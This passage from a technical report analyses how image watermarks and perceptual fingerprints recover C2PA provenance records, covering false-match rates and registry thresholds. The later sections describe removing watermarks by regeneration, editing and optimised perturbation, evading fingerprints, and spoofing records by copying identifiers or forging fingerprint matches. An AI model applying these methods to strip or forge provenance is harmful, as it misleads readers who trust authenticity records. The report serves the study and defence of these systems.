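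Neither the signature nor the hard binding reveals that a lookup has returned the wrong manifest. The wrong manifest is genuine, so its signature validates. The hard binding fails, but after re-encoding it would fail for the right manifest too. The software therefore needs strict criteria for accepting keys. Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that the false-match rate depends on the whole decision rule, not just on the watermark or fingerprint.

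### Watermarks in images that have none

The benchmark tested TrustMark's decoders on its 85 images before they were watermarked. Each image was decoded four times: unaltered, compressed, at half size and cropped. Variant P's decoder reported a valid watermark at least once for 5 of the 85 images (5.9%), compared with 8 images for Q, 10 for B and 13 for C (15.3%). Per decode, the rates ranged from 2.1% to 4.4%. In a larger test, variant Q reported a watermark in 2.71% of 18,000 altered copies of unmarked product photographs.

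These false detections come from the error correction. The extractor outputs 100 bits for any image, and the software accepts them if they are close enough to a valid string. In the 61-bit mode, BCH_5, "close enough" means within five flips among the 96 protected bits. The number of strings that close to any one valid string is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{96}{i}=64{,}593{,}561$$

There are 2⁶¹ valid strings, and they are far enough apart that none of these neighbourhoods overlap. The share of all 96-bit strings that the decoder accepts is therefore

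$$\frac{2^{61}\times 64{,}593{,}561}{2^{96}}\approx 0.0019$$

About 0.19% of random strings, or one in 530, decode successfully. At that rate, 340 attempts to decode would produce fewer than one false detection on average, but the benchmark had between 7 and 15 for each variant.

TrustMark's other modes probably account for much of the difference. The next table repeats the calculation for all four modes. The last column gives the chance that a random string also leads to a registered key if a repository holds a billion random keys in that mode.

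| Mode | Flips repaired | Random strings accepted | Random strings that lead to a registered key |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCH_SUPER | 8 | 0.0002% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| BCH_5 | 5 | 0.19% | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| BCH_4 | 4 | 1.3% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| BCH_3 | 3 | 7.0% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Modes that repair fewer bit flips accept more random strings. Going from five repairable flips to four removes seven parity bits, which makes valid strings 128 times as common. The number of strings that can be repaired to each valid one falls only about 19-fold, so the decoder accepts a larger share of random strings.

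If decoding fails in the mode that the version bits indicate, Adobe's Rust software tries the other three. About 8% of random strings would therefore pass in at least one of the four modes. A decoder that tried only the indicated mode would accept about 2.1%, if all four modes were equally likely to be indicated. The rates in the benchmark fall roughly between these two figures. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute the false detections to error correction in general, so the role of the weaker modes is inferred from the arithmetic. The picture's content may also matter, since TrustMark's decoders found a watermark in up to three of the eight unmarked panoramas.

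A browser that knows which mode a company uses can ignore the other modes. Accidental matches are especially unlikely with BCH_SUPER, which is another reason to use it for signpost watermarks, as the Content Authenticity Initiative recommends.

Most false detections return no record, because nobody registered the key, but they can still mislead people. A browser that finds a watermark but no manifest might tell the reader that a record probably existed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures have a TrustMark watermark and the decoder detects all 100. At a false-positive rate of 2.71%, it would also report watermarks in about 268 of the other 9,900, so more than seven in ten detections would be false. The browser should say that a record probably existed only if something else confirms the key, such as a ledger entry pointing to an offline repository.

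### Checking that the key is registered

The simplest protection is to trust a key only if a repository has a manifest under it. TrustMark identifiers for C2PA are random, so if a billion of the 2⁶¹ possible keys are in use, the chance that an accidental key is one of them is

$$\frac{10^9}{2^{61}}\approx 4.3\times10^{-10}$$

A false key has about a 4 in 10 billion chance of matching a registered one. Since only 0.19% of random strings decode in this mode, a browser would have to check about 1.2 trillion unmarked pictures, on average, to get one wrong record. This figure is calculated rather than measured, because the benchmark didn't include a comparison of TrustMark's false keys with the registered ones.

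Choosing the keys at random makes the calculation more reliable. The decoder may produce some keys more often than others when it reads unmarked images, but registered keys chosen at random are no more likely than any others to be the frequent ones. If an operator numbered its images from zero, all its keys would begin with a long run of zeros, and a decoder with a slight tendency to output zeros would produce these keys more often than the formula predicts.

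The registry check also catches most watermarks that the decoder has corrected to the wrong identifier, because that identifier is very unlikely to match another record's key.

Shorter payloads offer less protection against accidental matches. If a repository holds 100 million images and uses 32-bit keys, as WAM does, a random 32-bit string has a 2.3% chance of matching a registered key. The software would have to rely mostly on WAM's separate estimate of whether a watermark is present.

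### Testing against an expected payload

Software that already expects a particular key can simply count the matching bits, as in the earlier PixelSeal example. If the bits from an unmarked image behave like coin tosses, the chance that at least *k* of *n* match is

$$P(k,n)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}2^{-n}$$

When TrustMark decodes an unmarked image, an average of 50 of the 100 bits match a given payload by chance. Kazempourradi and colleagues require at least 74 matching bits, which happens by chance about 8 times in ten million. None of the unmarked images passed this test, although some of their decodes had produced valid codewords. The researchers also compared each decode with 50 unrelated payloads, for 17,000 comparisons per variant. The highest number of matching bits was 71, about what chance would produce.

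However, 85 images are too few to confirm a rate of one in a million. Even with no false matches, the true rate could be as high as 4.2%, and the researchers calculate that it would take 3,688 unmarked images to show that it is below 0.1%. The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the bits are random.

The expected payload also has to come from somewhere other than the watermark. If the browser decodes a key, fetches the manifest and tests the extracted bits against the payload recorded there, the test will pass automatically, because the decoder changed at most five bits to get that key. The test is informative if a fingerprint search found the manifest, or if the software knew the key in advance. It can then also confirm a watermark that is too damaged to decode, since the test allows up to 26 of the 100 bits to be wrong.

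A repository that compares the extracted bits with every key it holds needs a stricter limit, because at one chance in a million per key, a billion keys would produce up to a thousand false matches per search. With PixelSeal, the repository could require 192 of the 256 bits to match instead of 167, which would reduce expected false matches among a billion keys to about one per four million searches.

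### Why a larger registry needs a stricter fingerprint threshold

A fingerprint search has the same difficulty, because it compares the picture with every stored image. Let *p* be the average chance that an unregistered picture's fingerprint passes the threshold against one stored fingerprint, and let *N* be the number of stored fingerprints. Each comparison adds *p* to the expected number of false matches, so the total is

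$$\underbrace{p+p+\dots+p}_{N}=Np$$

This holds even if the comparisons are related, for example because many stored images look alike. The chance of at least one false match is at most *Np*, because every search with a false match adds at least one to the count. It can be lower, since one search may produce several false matches.

At the benchmark's main threshold, where *p* is one in ten million, *Np* is about 0.01, or 1%. In a separate set of 26,820 searches for unregistered images, DINOv2-S returned a wrong image 0.67% of the time and PDQ 1.0%, close to the calculated 1%.

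The same threshold would be far too loose for a registry of ten million images, where it would produce an average of one false match per search. To keep the chance of a false match below 1%, an operator needs

$$p\le\frac{0.01}{10{,}000{,}000}=10^{-9}$$

Setting such a threshold takes a lot of test data. Kazempourradi and colleagues used 27,684 searches for calibration, or about 2.7 billion comparisons. At a *p* of 10⁻⁹, fewer than three of these should be false matches. The researchers required at least five to report a threshold, so the strictest level they could test was 10⁻⁸. Tightening *p* from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ reduced the share of altered copies identified from 61.2% to 57.1% for DINOv2-S and from 71.2% to 69.7% for SSCD. How much these shares would change at 10⁻⁹ is unknown.

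Dividing the images among many repositories doesn't avoid the problem. If a browser sends its query to all of them, *N* is the total number of images they hold. An operator also has to tighten its threshold as its own collection grows.

Even a 1% false-match rate is high if most pictures were never registered. Suppose a browser looks up 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are in the registry. If it finds the right record for 61 of those 100 and wrongly matches 1% of the other 9,900, it will show 61 correct records and 99 wrong ones. The browser can avoid this by using the fingerprint only to confirm a record found through a watermark, because it then compares the fingerprint with just one record (*N* = 1).

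### Near-copies

Some images are more prone to false matches than others. The benchmark's product photographs come from a catalogue in which the same artwork appears on cases for different phones, and the same ring appears with different stones. Before the main tests, the researchers removed such near-copies of registered images. They counted two photographs as near-copies if they were very similar by any of three fingerprints (PDQ, SSCD or the larger DINOv2). This excluded 6,015 of the 100,000 other images meant for the registry and 486 of the 2,000 images meant for testing false matches.

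They then repeated the evaluation twice, once with a narrower definition that required two of the three fingerprints to agree, and once without removing anything. The table shows the share of altered copies that some of the methods identified at a threshold that allowed false matches in 1% of searches.

| Fingerprint | Any one method flags a near-copy | Two methods must agree | Nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
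| Contest winner | 76.2% | 70.4% | 21.3% |
| SSCD | 72.5% | 60.1% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-S | 62.5% | 54.6% | 19.4% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 47.6% | 21.4% |
| ISCC, 256 bits | 46.6% | 44.8% | 21.1% |

With the near-copies left in, detection fell below 24% for all ten methods. They still ranked the right originals first almost as often, but the threshold was much stricter. Nearly a quarter of the unregistered test images were near-copies of something in the registry, so a 1% limit on false matches required the software to reject almost all of them. A threshold strict enough to separate two phone cases with the same artwork also rejects many cropped or captioned copies, because they resemble their originals less than the two cases resemble each other.

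The results in the first column may make PDQ, SSCD and DINOv2 look better than they are. These fingerprints were used to help decide which pairs to remove, so the cleaned test lacks many of the pairs that are hardest to tell apart with them.

Lookups rarely confused different photographs of the same product. Even the worst method, SSCD, matched only 0.7% of them to the registered picture. False matches were much more common with recoloured or remounted versions of the same photograph. SSCD matched 139 of 216 such test images to the registered version, compared with 96 for DINOv2-S and 31 for PDQ.

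These matches are correct if the reader wants to know where the artwork came from, but wrong if she wants to know which manifest someone signed for this exact image. Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest that a service for tracing an artwork's origin should group variants under one entry, and that a match should only ever point to candidate manifests. Grouping is harder when the variants have different signers, since the reader then has to work out whose record applies.

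Image generators can create near-copies too. If a user asks for the flood picture again with a red bus instead of a blue one, the two images may be almost identical but have separate manifests. Showing the wrong manifest might do little harm if both images came from the same company within a minute, but more if one was a later edit by somebody else. A watermark can distinguish the versions because each has its own random key. When Bui and colleagues introduced TrustMark, they similarly described near-duplicate search as inexact and a watermark as the alternative.

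### Does a second check remove false matches?

An operator could try to find more altered copies with a loose threshold, then remove the false matches with a more careful comparison. Collomosse and Parsons found Adobe's comparator network essential for this, but the second stage that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested did not improve detection at the same level of false matches.

Their geometric check used two algorithms. SIFT finds distinctive points in both images, such as the corner of a window, and pairs up those that look alike. RANSAC then searches for a single transformation, such as a shift combined with a rotation, that would line up as many pairs as possible. The software accepts the match only if enough pairs, called inliers, fit that transformation.

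The table shows the results for DINOv2-S. The last column counts wrong matches among the 26,820 searches for unregistered images.

| Fingerprint threshold | Inliers required | Altered copies identified | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No second check | 61.2% | 180 |
| Slightly looser | 12 | 60.4% | 104 |
| Slightly looser | 278 | 20.6% | 0 |
| Much looser | 12 | 79.3% | 4,390 |
| Much looser | 266 | 26.8% | 146 |

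With a much looser threshold and a minimum of 12 inliers, the software identified 79.3% of the altered copies but also returned a wrong image in 16% of searches for unregistered images. Raising the minimum to 266 inliers reduced false matches to an acceptable rate but also rejected most of the correct matches. Many of the remaining false matches were near-copies. Two phone cases with the same artwork, for example, line up geometrically as well as two copies of one photograph.

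The check still has some value. With the slightly looser threshold, requiring 12 inliers removed about four in ten false matches and lowered detection by less than one percentage point. With PDQ, the check halved false matches, from 267 to 134, and lowered detection from 49.5% to 48.1%. An operator that cares more about wrong records than missed ones might accept the lower detection rate, though it would have to store the original images.

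These results don't contradict Adobe's experience, because the two systems differ. SIFT and RANSAC use fixed rules to measure whether two images share content, while Adobe's comparator, a neural network, could in principle learn to tell a recoloured version from a compressed one. Adobe's comparator also has more errors to correct, because Adobe's first stage searches with heavily compressed keys, while the benchmark used full DINOv2 descriptors. Finally, Adobe checks a whole shortlist, but the benchmark checked only the top candidate, so it could not recover a correct image ranked second.

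Collomosse and Parsons give no false-match rate for the comparator, and the benchmark doesn't cover it, so it's unclear how well it handles near-copies.

According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, manifests commonly contain a thumbnail, so the reader can sometimes make a final check by comparing it with the picture on her screen. She would see at a glance that a football match's record doesn't belong to the flood picture, but she could easily miss the difference between two versions of the same street.

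## Can someone deliberately defeat both the watermark and the hash?

So far, the flood picture has lost its keys by accident. But someone may want to break an image's link to its record deliberately, perhaps to pass off an AI image as a photograph or to reuse a press photograph without credit. Removing the manifest takes no skill, since many platforms already strip it. It is harder to make the watermark unreadable and keep the fingerprint from matching without spoiling the picture.

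*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a 2025 survey, counts a removal attack as successful if the decoder returns the wrong message or no longer finds the mark. Most experiments measure only whether the mark is still detectable, meaning that enough bits match the expected message. In one experiment described below, 59 of 96 was enough. A lookup needs far more matching bits; in TrustMark's 61-bit mode, six wrong bits usually make it fail. Published removal rates therefore tend to understate the damage to recovery, because an image that still counts as watermarked may no longer lead to its manifest.

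### What each attacker has to know

Researchers call an attacker who has the decoder "white-box" and one who doesn't know how it works "black-box". The main kinds of attack differ a good deal in what they require.

| Attack | How it works | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | A generative model redraws the picture from a noisy copy | The image and a generative model |
| Diffusion-based editing | The same thing happens as a side effect of an edit | The image and an editing program |
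| Optimised perturbation | Software calculates tiny pixel changes that mislead a decoder or fingerprint | The network under attack, or a similar one |
| Repeated queries | The attacker keeps altering the image and checking whether the mark is still there | A detector's answers, but not its code |

An attacker who has the watermark's decoder can create an optimised perturbation. He calculates how each pixel affects the decoder's errors, as the training software does, but changes the pixels to increase those errors. According to the survey, he aims for about 50% correct bits, as an unmarked image would give. If every bit were wrong, anyone could recover the message by flipping them all. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier work in which such perturbations evaded watermark detectors with less visible change than JPEG compression or blurring.

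### Attacks through a public detector

Young and colleagues warn of "oracle attacks", in which someone uses a public detector to check whether each attempt to remove a watermark has worked. They want companies to add safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before opening a detector to the public. If an image carries two watermarks and the public can test for only one, the attacker can't tell whether the other has survived.

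This advice is hard to follow when the watermark is used for recovery. Any reader's browser is supposed to be able to read the flood picture's watermark, so any attacker can read it too. TrustMark's decoder is open source, so an attacker can run it on his own computer as often as he likes. A company that keeps its decoder on its own servers can limit the number of queries and watch for long series of nearly identical images, but readers then have to send it their pictures.

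Similarity scores can also help an attacker. If a service returns a score with each match, someone trying to evade a fingerprint could see whether each attempt lowers it. Returning matches without scores reveals less information.

### Why regeneration removes faint watermarks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, assume a black-box attacker who has only the marked image, can't query the detector, and doesn't know which watermark the image carries. The attacker converts the picture into another representation, usually a more compact one, adds random noise, and uses a model to reconstruct a clean picture. The model has learned what things like wet asphalt look like, so it can fill in plausible detail, but it has no information about which faint pattern the watermark had added.

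The researchers prove a limit on every possible detector, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let Δ be the total distance between the marked and unmarked pictures, σ the strength of the noise, and *L* the factor by which the new representation shrinks or enlarges the watermark. If a detector wrongly flags a share ε of unmarked pictures, then after the attack it misses at least this share of the marked ones:

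$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)-\frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *L*Δ/σ is 1 and the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pictures, it misses at least 91% of the marked ones. If it wrongly flags only one unmarked picture in a million, it misses at least 99.99%.

However, the guarantee requires a lot of noise. Δ adds up the watermark over the entire picture, while σ is the noise on each value. For a 40 dB watermark on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, Δ is about 1,100 brightness levels, and noise that strong on every pixel would destroy the picture too. The guarantee is useful only if the new representation first discards most of the watermark, so that *L* is far below 1. Zhao and colleagues found that neural representations shrink existing watermarks substantially, but they have no practical upper limit on *L* for all watermarks. They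 concede that a watermark designed to exploit a network's weaknesses would be more resilient, though only against attacks that use such networks.

A second theorem, on image quality, shows that a model that can restore a noisy copy of the unmarked picture can restore a noisy copy of the marked one almost as reliably. This doesn't guarantee a good picture at every noise level, since the model may fail on both.

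In practice, decoders failed with less noise than the theorem requires, presumably because they are far from the best possible detectors. The researchers attacked four watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 generated images, and regeneration removed three of the watermarks over 99% of the time. For RivaGAN, one of those three, they could remove 98% of the marks while keeping the PSNR above 30 dB, which means a typical error below about eight brightness levels.

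The fourth, StegaStamp, was designed to survive printing and rephotographing. Removing it took much more noise, which degraded the image more. But adding StegaStamp also does more damage than adding the others. Its marked photographs had a PSNR of 28.5 dB, compared with 39 to 42 dB for the others, and were noticeably blurred. The experiments did not include TrustMark or PixelSeal. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, both were at least as faint at their usual settings as the three marks that failed, so they are probably not much harder to remove.

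### The general impossibility argument

This theorem need not apply to a watermark that changes the picture a lot, for instance by influencing its composition. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader argument that covers such watermarks too, even if their detector is secret.

An attacker can escape a watermark detector by repeatedly making small random changes to a watermarked picture, keeping each change only if the result is at least as good as the original. After enough rounds, the picture no longer depends on the one he started with. It is effectively a random pick from all the good responses to the same prompt, such as "a flooded high street". A detector that rarely gives false alarms can count only a small share of those pictures as watermarked. The chance that it flags the attacker's picture is therefore no higher than its false-positive rate,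 so a detector with fewer false alarms is easier to escape.

The proof has two main assumptions. The attacker needs a way to judge quality, which Zhang and colleagues expect to get easier as AI models improve. He also needs a source of random changes that preserve quality reasonably often and can eventually lead him to any good picture. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which re-examines the theorem, states this second condition more precisely: for every quality level above a minimum, he must be able to get from any picture that meets that level to any other without passing through one that falls below it. The paper notes that aiming for the median quality of the generator's output reduces the attacker's chance of success to roughly half the maximum.

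Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack, and it removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks, including Stable Signature, with minor loss of quality. The theorem gives no practical limit on how many rounds an attacker needs, and the number could be enormous if the random changes move slowly through the range of good pictures.

The proof by Zhang and colleagues has a more basic limitation when applied to recovering a manifest. It requires the attacker's final picture only to be as good as the original, so that picture may show a different street. The flood picture's manifest would then no longer describe it, and the lookup ought to fail. The proof also excludes "weak" watermarks, which have to survive only a defined set of changes. Zhang and colleagues say these can still be useful for tracing a particular image, which is what a soft binding does.

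The regeneration theorem covers attacks that keep the picture the same, but its result depends on how faint the watermark is. The broader theorem covers strong watermarks, though the attack may change the picture. Neither theorem covers fingerprints or shows how often people will remove watermarks.

### Editing that removes the watermark as a side effect

Someone who asks an AI photo editor to brighten the sky may have no interest in the watermark. But many editors use diffusion models, which add noise and reconstruct the image much as a regeneration attack does. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, analyse what this does to a watermark. At step *t*, the noisy picture is

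$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+w)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where *x* is the picture, *w* the watermark and ε random noise. A stronger edit starts from a smaller α̅, with more noise. The formula shrinks the picture and the watermark by the same factor, but the picture is much stronger to begin with, and the model has learned to restore pictures. It tends to treat the watermark as one more unnatural disturbance and remove it.

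A rough calculation shows how little noise it takes to lose an identifier. Suppose a picture of 256 by 256 pixels carries 100 bits in a watermark that shifts each brightness value by about 2.5 levels, and the editor adds noise of about 100 levels relative to the picture. Each bit has nearly 2,000 values to itself, so averaging improves its signal by a factor of about 44. The signal is then

$$\frac{2.5\times 44}{100}\approx 1.1$$

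times as strong as the noise. Even an ideal decoder would misread about 13 of the 100 bits, and TrustMark can repair at most eight, in its most tolerant mode. Yet a detector that knew the expected message could combine all 100 bits and would almost certainly still find the watermark. The model's reconstruction can't bring back the lost bits, because the model never knew the message, and it may remove much of what remains.

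An edit to one corner can damage the watermark elsewhere, because the editor may redraw the whole picture. Qi and colleagues also argue that error correction helps little after strong edits, when the decoder's output is close to random guessing. But their tables contain hypothetical values chosen to match trends in earlier research, so the paper doesn't measure how often editing removes watermarks.

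### The NeurIPS 2024 removal contest

The contest "Erasing the Invisible", held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, measured how well entrants could remove watermarks. It had two tracks of 300 watermarked images each. In the black-box track, entrants knew nothing about the watermarks. In the "beige-box" track, they knew the watermarking methods but not the exact parameters or the image generator. Half of the beige-box images carried a modified StegaStamp mark, and the other half carried a variant of Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the noise that the generator starts from.

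The organisers scored each entry on the share of images in which their detector still found the watermark, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They also combined several measures of image quality into one score, where lower means less damage. Teams could check their results on the leaderboard up to five times a day, so even the black-box entrants got some feedback. The table shows the top three teams in each track, as reported in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025).

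| Track | Rank | Watermarks still detected | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 1 | 4.3% | 0.136 |
| Black-box | 2 | 6.3% | 0.158 |
| Black-box | 3 | 8.7% | 0.177 |
| Beige-box | 1 | 3.7% | 0.153 |
| Beige-box | 2 | 5.0% | 0.176 |
| Beige-box | 3 | 12.7% | 0.222 |

Shamshad and colleagues, who won both tracks, left the watermark detectable in about 13 of the 300 black-box images and 11 of the 300 beige-box ones. Knowing the watermarking method apparently gave them little advantage, though the two tracks may have used different watermarks. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes another entry, which came fifth out of 65 and removed the StegaStamp mark from all 150 images that had it, with a quality score of 0.130.

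The winners call the effect on image quality negligible, which is true only by some standards. They report a PSNR of 28.1 dB for their attack on StegaStamp, or a typical error of about ten brightness levels. Many professionals reject a watermark if it brings the PSNR below 40 dB, so one who compared the images before and after the attack might well object. But a reader who sees the flood picture on social media doesn't have the earlier version to compare it with.

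### Defences and how they have fared

Even a stronger watermark can be removed. StegaStamp resisted regeneration best in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but it visibly blurred the images. A year later, contest entrants removed a version of it almost completely.

Zhao and colleagues suggested semantic watermarks instead, which are allowed to change the picture noticeably as long as its content stays similar. One of these, Tree-Ring, withstood their attacks. In the contest's beige-box track, however, the winners failed on 11 images in total, so they removed Tree-Ring from at least 139 of the 150 images that carried it. The survey also describes a newer kind of regeneration that starts from fresh noise instead of a noisy copy of the marked picture, so the starting point contains no trace of the watermark.

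Watermarks could also be trained on generative edits, as TrustMark was on compression and blur. VINE, a recent watermark built on a diffusion model, was trained on simpler distortions that stand in for such edits. Qi and colleagues propose training with the editing models themselves, but they point out that this is expensive and that the watermark may survive only edits by the models used in training. Their comparison of VINE with older watermarks uses hypothetical values, so it doesn't show how much this kind of training helps.

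Secret keys are a better defence for a company that only wants to recognise its own images than for metadata recovery. The company can keep the decoder private, use several keys and change them if one leaks. But recovery only works if strangers' browsers can read the identifier, directly or through a service. Secrecy also didn't protect the watermarks in the black-box track.

### Evading a fingerprint

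A fingerprint adds nothing to the picture that an attacker could remove, so the attacker has to change the picture until its fingerprint no longer matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested changes optimised to do this on 100 registered product photographs per setting. They limited how far any brightness value could move, then ran the real fingerprint software to check whether each altered photograph still matched.

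An attacker who knew the fingerprint network could defeat SSCD, DINOv2 and the contest winner on every image by changing pixel values by at most 2 levels out of 255. The altered photographs had a PSNR of 47.3 dB, which makes the changes harder to see than TrustMark-Q's watermark. Learned descriptors are easy to mislead because they respond smoothly to small pixel changes. Software can therefore calculate which way to change each pixel, and the effects of hundreds of thousands of tiny changes add up.

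The older hashes turn their measurements into bits, which gives the attacker less information. The researchers got around this by attacking a smooth approximation of each hash.

| Fingerprint | Evaded at 2 levels | Evaded at 4 levels | Evaded at 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD, DINOv2, contest winner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PDQ | 22% | 56% | 97% |
| ISCC | 81% | not shown | not shown |

The researchers also tested attackers who don't have the right fingerprint and optimise against other networks instead. Perturbations of up to 8 levels, built using DINOv2, SSCD and OpenCLIP, evaded the contest winner for 10% of the images and PDQ for none. But perturbations of only 2 levels evaded ISCC for 54% of the images, because they disturbed its trimming of white borders.

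The same perturbations defeated every version of DINOv2, including the 256-bit code that Kazempourradi and colleagues make with a random matrix. Keeping that matrix secret would offer little protection, because an attacker can target DINOv2 itself, which is public.

PDQ's result is encouraging, but it doesn't mean PDQ is secure. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier black-box attacks that evaded both PDQ and PhotoDNA, another hash used to find known harmful images. PDQ's code is public, so an attacker can test any number of versions of a picture on their own computer. They could also crop the picture, which PDQ handles badly.

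Training a fingerprint to resist perturbations can make it worse at identifying ordinary altered copies. DINOHash, a 96-bit hash based on DINOv2 and trained this way, identified only 23.7% of such copies in the benchmark, compared with 61.2% for the small version of DINOv2. DINOHash's much shorter code may account for part of the gap.

### Does the fingerprint still work after watermark removal?

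A system that uses both a watermark and a fingerprint seems able to withstand regeneration. The attack removes the watermark's faint pattern but keeps the visible scene, which the fingerprint describes. If this is right, a fingerprint search will still find the manifest after an attacker regenerates the flood picture.

The evidence for this is indirect. Kazempourradi and colleagues did not test fingerprints on fully regenerated pictures, and neither Zhao and colleagues nor the contest organisers measured fingerprint matches. The closest test in the benchmark used local edits that changed at most a quarter of each picture, whereas regeneration redraws the whole picture.

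Still, a light regeneration probably leaves most fingerprints intact. PDQ, for example, depends only on broad patterns, and an average error of eight brightness levels, spread over fine detail, should barely affect those. A heavier regeneration might move a window or change the texture of the water, and whether the fingerprint still matched would then depend on the threshold. A simple experiment could settle this by regenerating registered pictures at several strengths and counting how many still match.

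Even if the fingerprint survives when the watermark is removed, it may not help the reader. A browser that starts a lookup only after detecting a watermark will never search. Software that does search will have only a fingerprint match, which Young and colleagues rate as low-confidence.

An attacker who expects a fingerprint search can regenerate the picture and then perturb it. C2PA manifests name the fingerprint algorithm, so he can easily find out which one to target. The operator could secretly index a second fingerprint of a different type. The transfer tests suggest that an attack on DINOv2 would often fail against PDQ, although the researchers didn't try to evade both at once.

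### Casual removers, skilled removers and unmarked generators

Qi and colleagues distinguish people who edit an image for ordinary reasons, people who choose an edit because they suspect it will weaken the watermark, and attackers who optimise against the decoder. The first two groups need no technical knowledge and may not need a generative model, because a large crop or a screenshot layout can defeat both the watermark and the hash. Someone who casually tries to remove them usually can't tell whether it worked, so he may post a picture that looks unmarked to him but still leads to its manifest.

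A skilled attacker can test each attempt against a public decoder and tailor the changes to a particular fingerprint. Removing a faint watermark takes less skill, because regeneration works without any knowledge of the scheme, and once someone has turned the method into a program, other people can use it without understanding it. Evading an unknown fingerprint by optimisation still takes expertise, or at least luck.

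Someone who wants an unmarked AI image can more simply use a generator that doesn't mark its output. Several open-source generators run on a home computer, where the user can skip any separate watermarking step. The image then has no manifest or watermark to remove and, unless someone registers it later, no fingerprint in any repository. Watermarks can still help identify AI images made by people who prefer a particular company's generator or don't think about provenance, but they do little to stop a determined forger.

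This option doesn't help someone who wants to steal an existing picture. A person who reposts a press photograph without credit needs it to stay recognisably intact, and any change that moves its fingerprint further from the original's may make it less useful to him. He can still evade a fingerprint he knows by making changes too small to see, but he has no reason to try unless he knows that the agency has registered its archive.

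## Can a recovered record be forged, and what does a genuine one prove?

A forger can't write a false manifest in a company's name without its private key, but he can make an image point to a genuine manifest that belongs to a different image, so that a lookup returns the wrong record. Researchers call this spoofing.

### Copying an identifier onto another picture

A forger who wants to pass off an AI-generated picture of a riot as press photography can read the identifier from a news agency's watermarked photograph and embed it in his own picture. A reader's browser then decodes the identifier, fetches the agency's manifest and finds a valid signature. The same method can attach an AI image's record to a real photograph.

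Forging a TrustMark watermark takes little skill because the decoder and embedder are public. If a company keeps its embedder secret, the forger has to extract the pattern from one image and insert it into another. Young and colleagues call this difficult with signal processing but not impossible, especially with machine learning.

C2PA describes two related attacks in which the forger signs a manifest of his own. In the first, he replaces the manifest in a photojournalist's picture but leaves her watermark in place. A watermark lookup still retrieves her manifest, so the reader can compare the two. In the second, he makes the watermark in a journalist's recording unreadable, embeds a new one and registers his own manifest under it. The lookup then returns his manifest. A fingerprint comparison would pass too, since he can compute the fingerprint from his own version. The reader's only clue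 is that the manifest has the forger's signature instead of the journalist's, which helps only if the reader knows whose name to expect.

### Can a forger fool the fingerprint check too?

C2PA's optional defence against a copied watermark is to compare the picture's fingerprint with the one in the recovered manifest. The forger can't replace the stored fingerprint, because the signature covers it. To pass the comparison, he has to adjust his riot picture until its fingerprint comes close to that of the agency's photograph, without visibly changing the riot.

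Kazempourradi and colleagues tested such forgeries alongside their evasion attacks. They made small changes to unrelated images and counted an attempt as successful if the chosen target came first in a search of the whole registry and passed a strict threshold. Changing brightness values by at most 4 levels out of 255 succeeded for 87% of images against the contest winner and 60% against SSCD. At 8 levels, the rates rose to 100% and 97%, while the rate against the small version of DINOv2 was 36%. The older hashes were much harder to forge. Even at 16 levels, which lowered the PSNR to 28.9 dB, the attack succeeded for only 6% of images against PDQ and 4% against ISCC.

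The copy detectors respond smoothly to pixel changes, which helps them recognise ordinary altered copies but also makes them easy to evade and their matches easy to forge.

In this experiment, the confirmation step is easier to fool than the search, because the forged picture only has to come close to one stored fingerprint. It doesn't have to be closer to that fingerprint than to every other one in the registry. An operator who loosens the threshold for this comparison so that more genuine copies pass also makes forgery easier.

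The researchers didn't combine a forged fingerprint with a copied watermark, but a determined forger probably could, since TrustMark survives ordinary compression and he can run both programs on his own computer until the picture passes both. Keeping the fingerprint out of the manifest wouldn't stop him if he has a copy of the agency's photograph and knows the algorithm, because he can compute the fingerprint himself.

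On this evidence, PDQ looks like a better choice than SSCD for confirming records. However, it rejects genuine copies that have been cropped, and Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier attacks on perceptual hashes that produced forged matches. An operator could require both PDQ and a learned descriptor to match, but genuine copies would then have to pass both tests too.

A person is harder to fool this way, because a riot picture changed so slightly that it still shows a riot will look nothing like the thumbnail in the agency's manifest. Young and colleagues therefore recommend human review of fingerprint matches, although it is too slow for every picture on a website.

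A forger needs none of these techniques if he starts from a picture that already has a genuine record. He can change the words on a protester's sign in the agency's photograph and post the result. The watermark and the fingerprint would probably both survive such a small edit, so the browser would show the agency's genuine record beside the doctored picture.

If the repository has kept the original image, software can compare the copy with it to look for the edit. In the benchmark's test of this method, replaced text was the easiest change to locate, scoring 0.93 out of 1, followed by recolouring at 0.84. Objects that an AI tool had removed and painted over were the hardest, at 0.56, because filling in a plain background changes few pixels.

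### Why the watermark doesn't contain a signature

Copying a watermark onto another image would be pointless if the watermark contained a digital signature for the original picture, because the signature would fail on any other image. Anyone could check the signature without a repository. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such a watermark can survive ordinary processing, be impossible to forge without the secret key, and be checked by anyone with public software.

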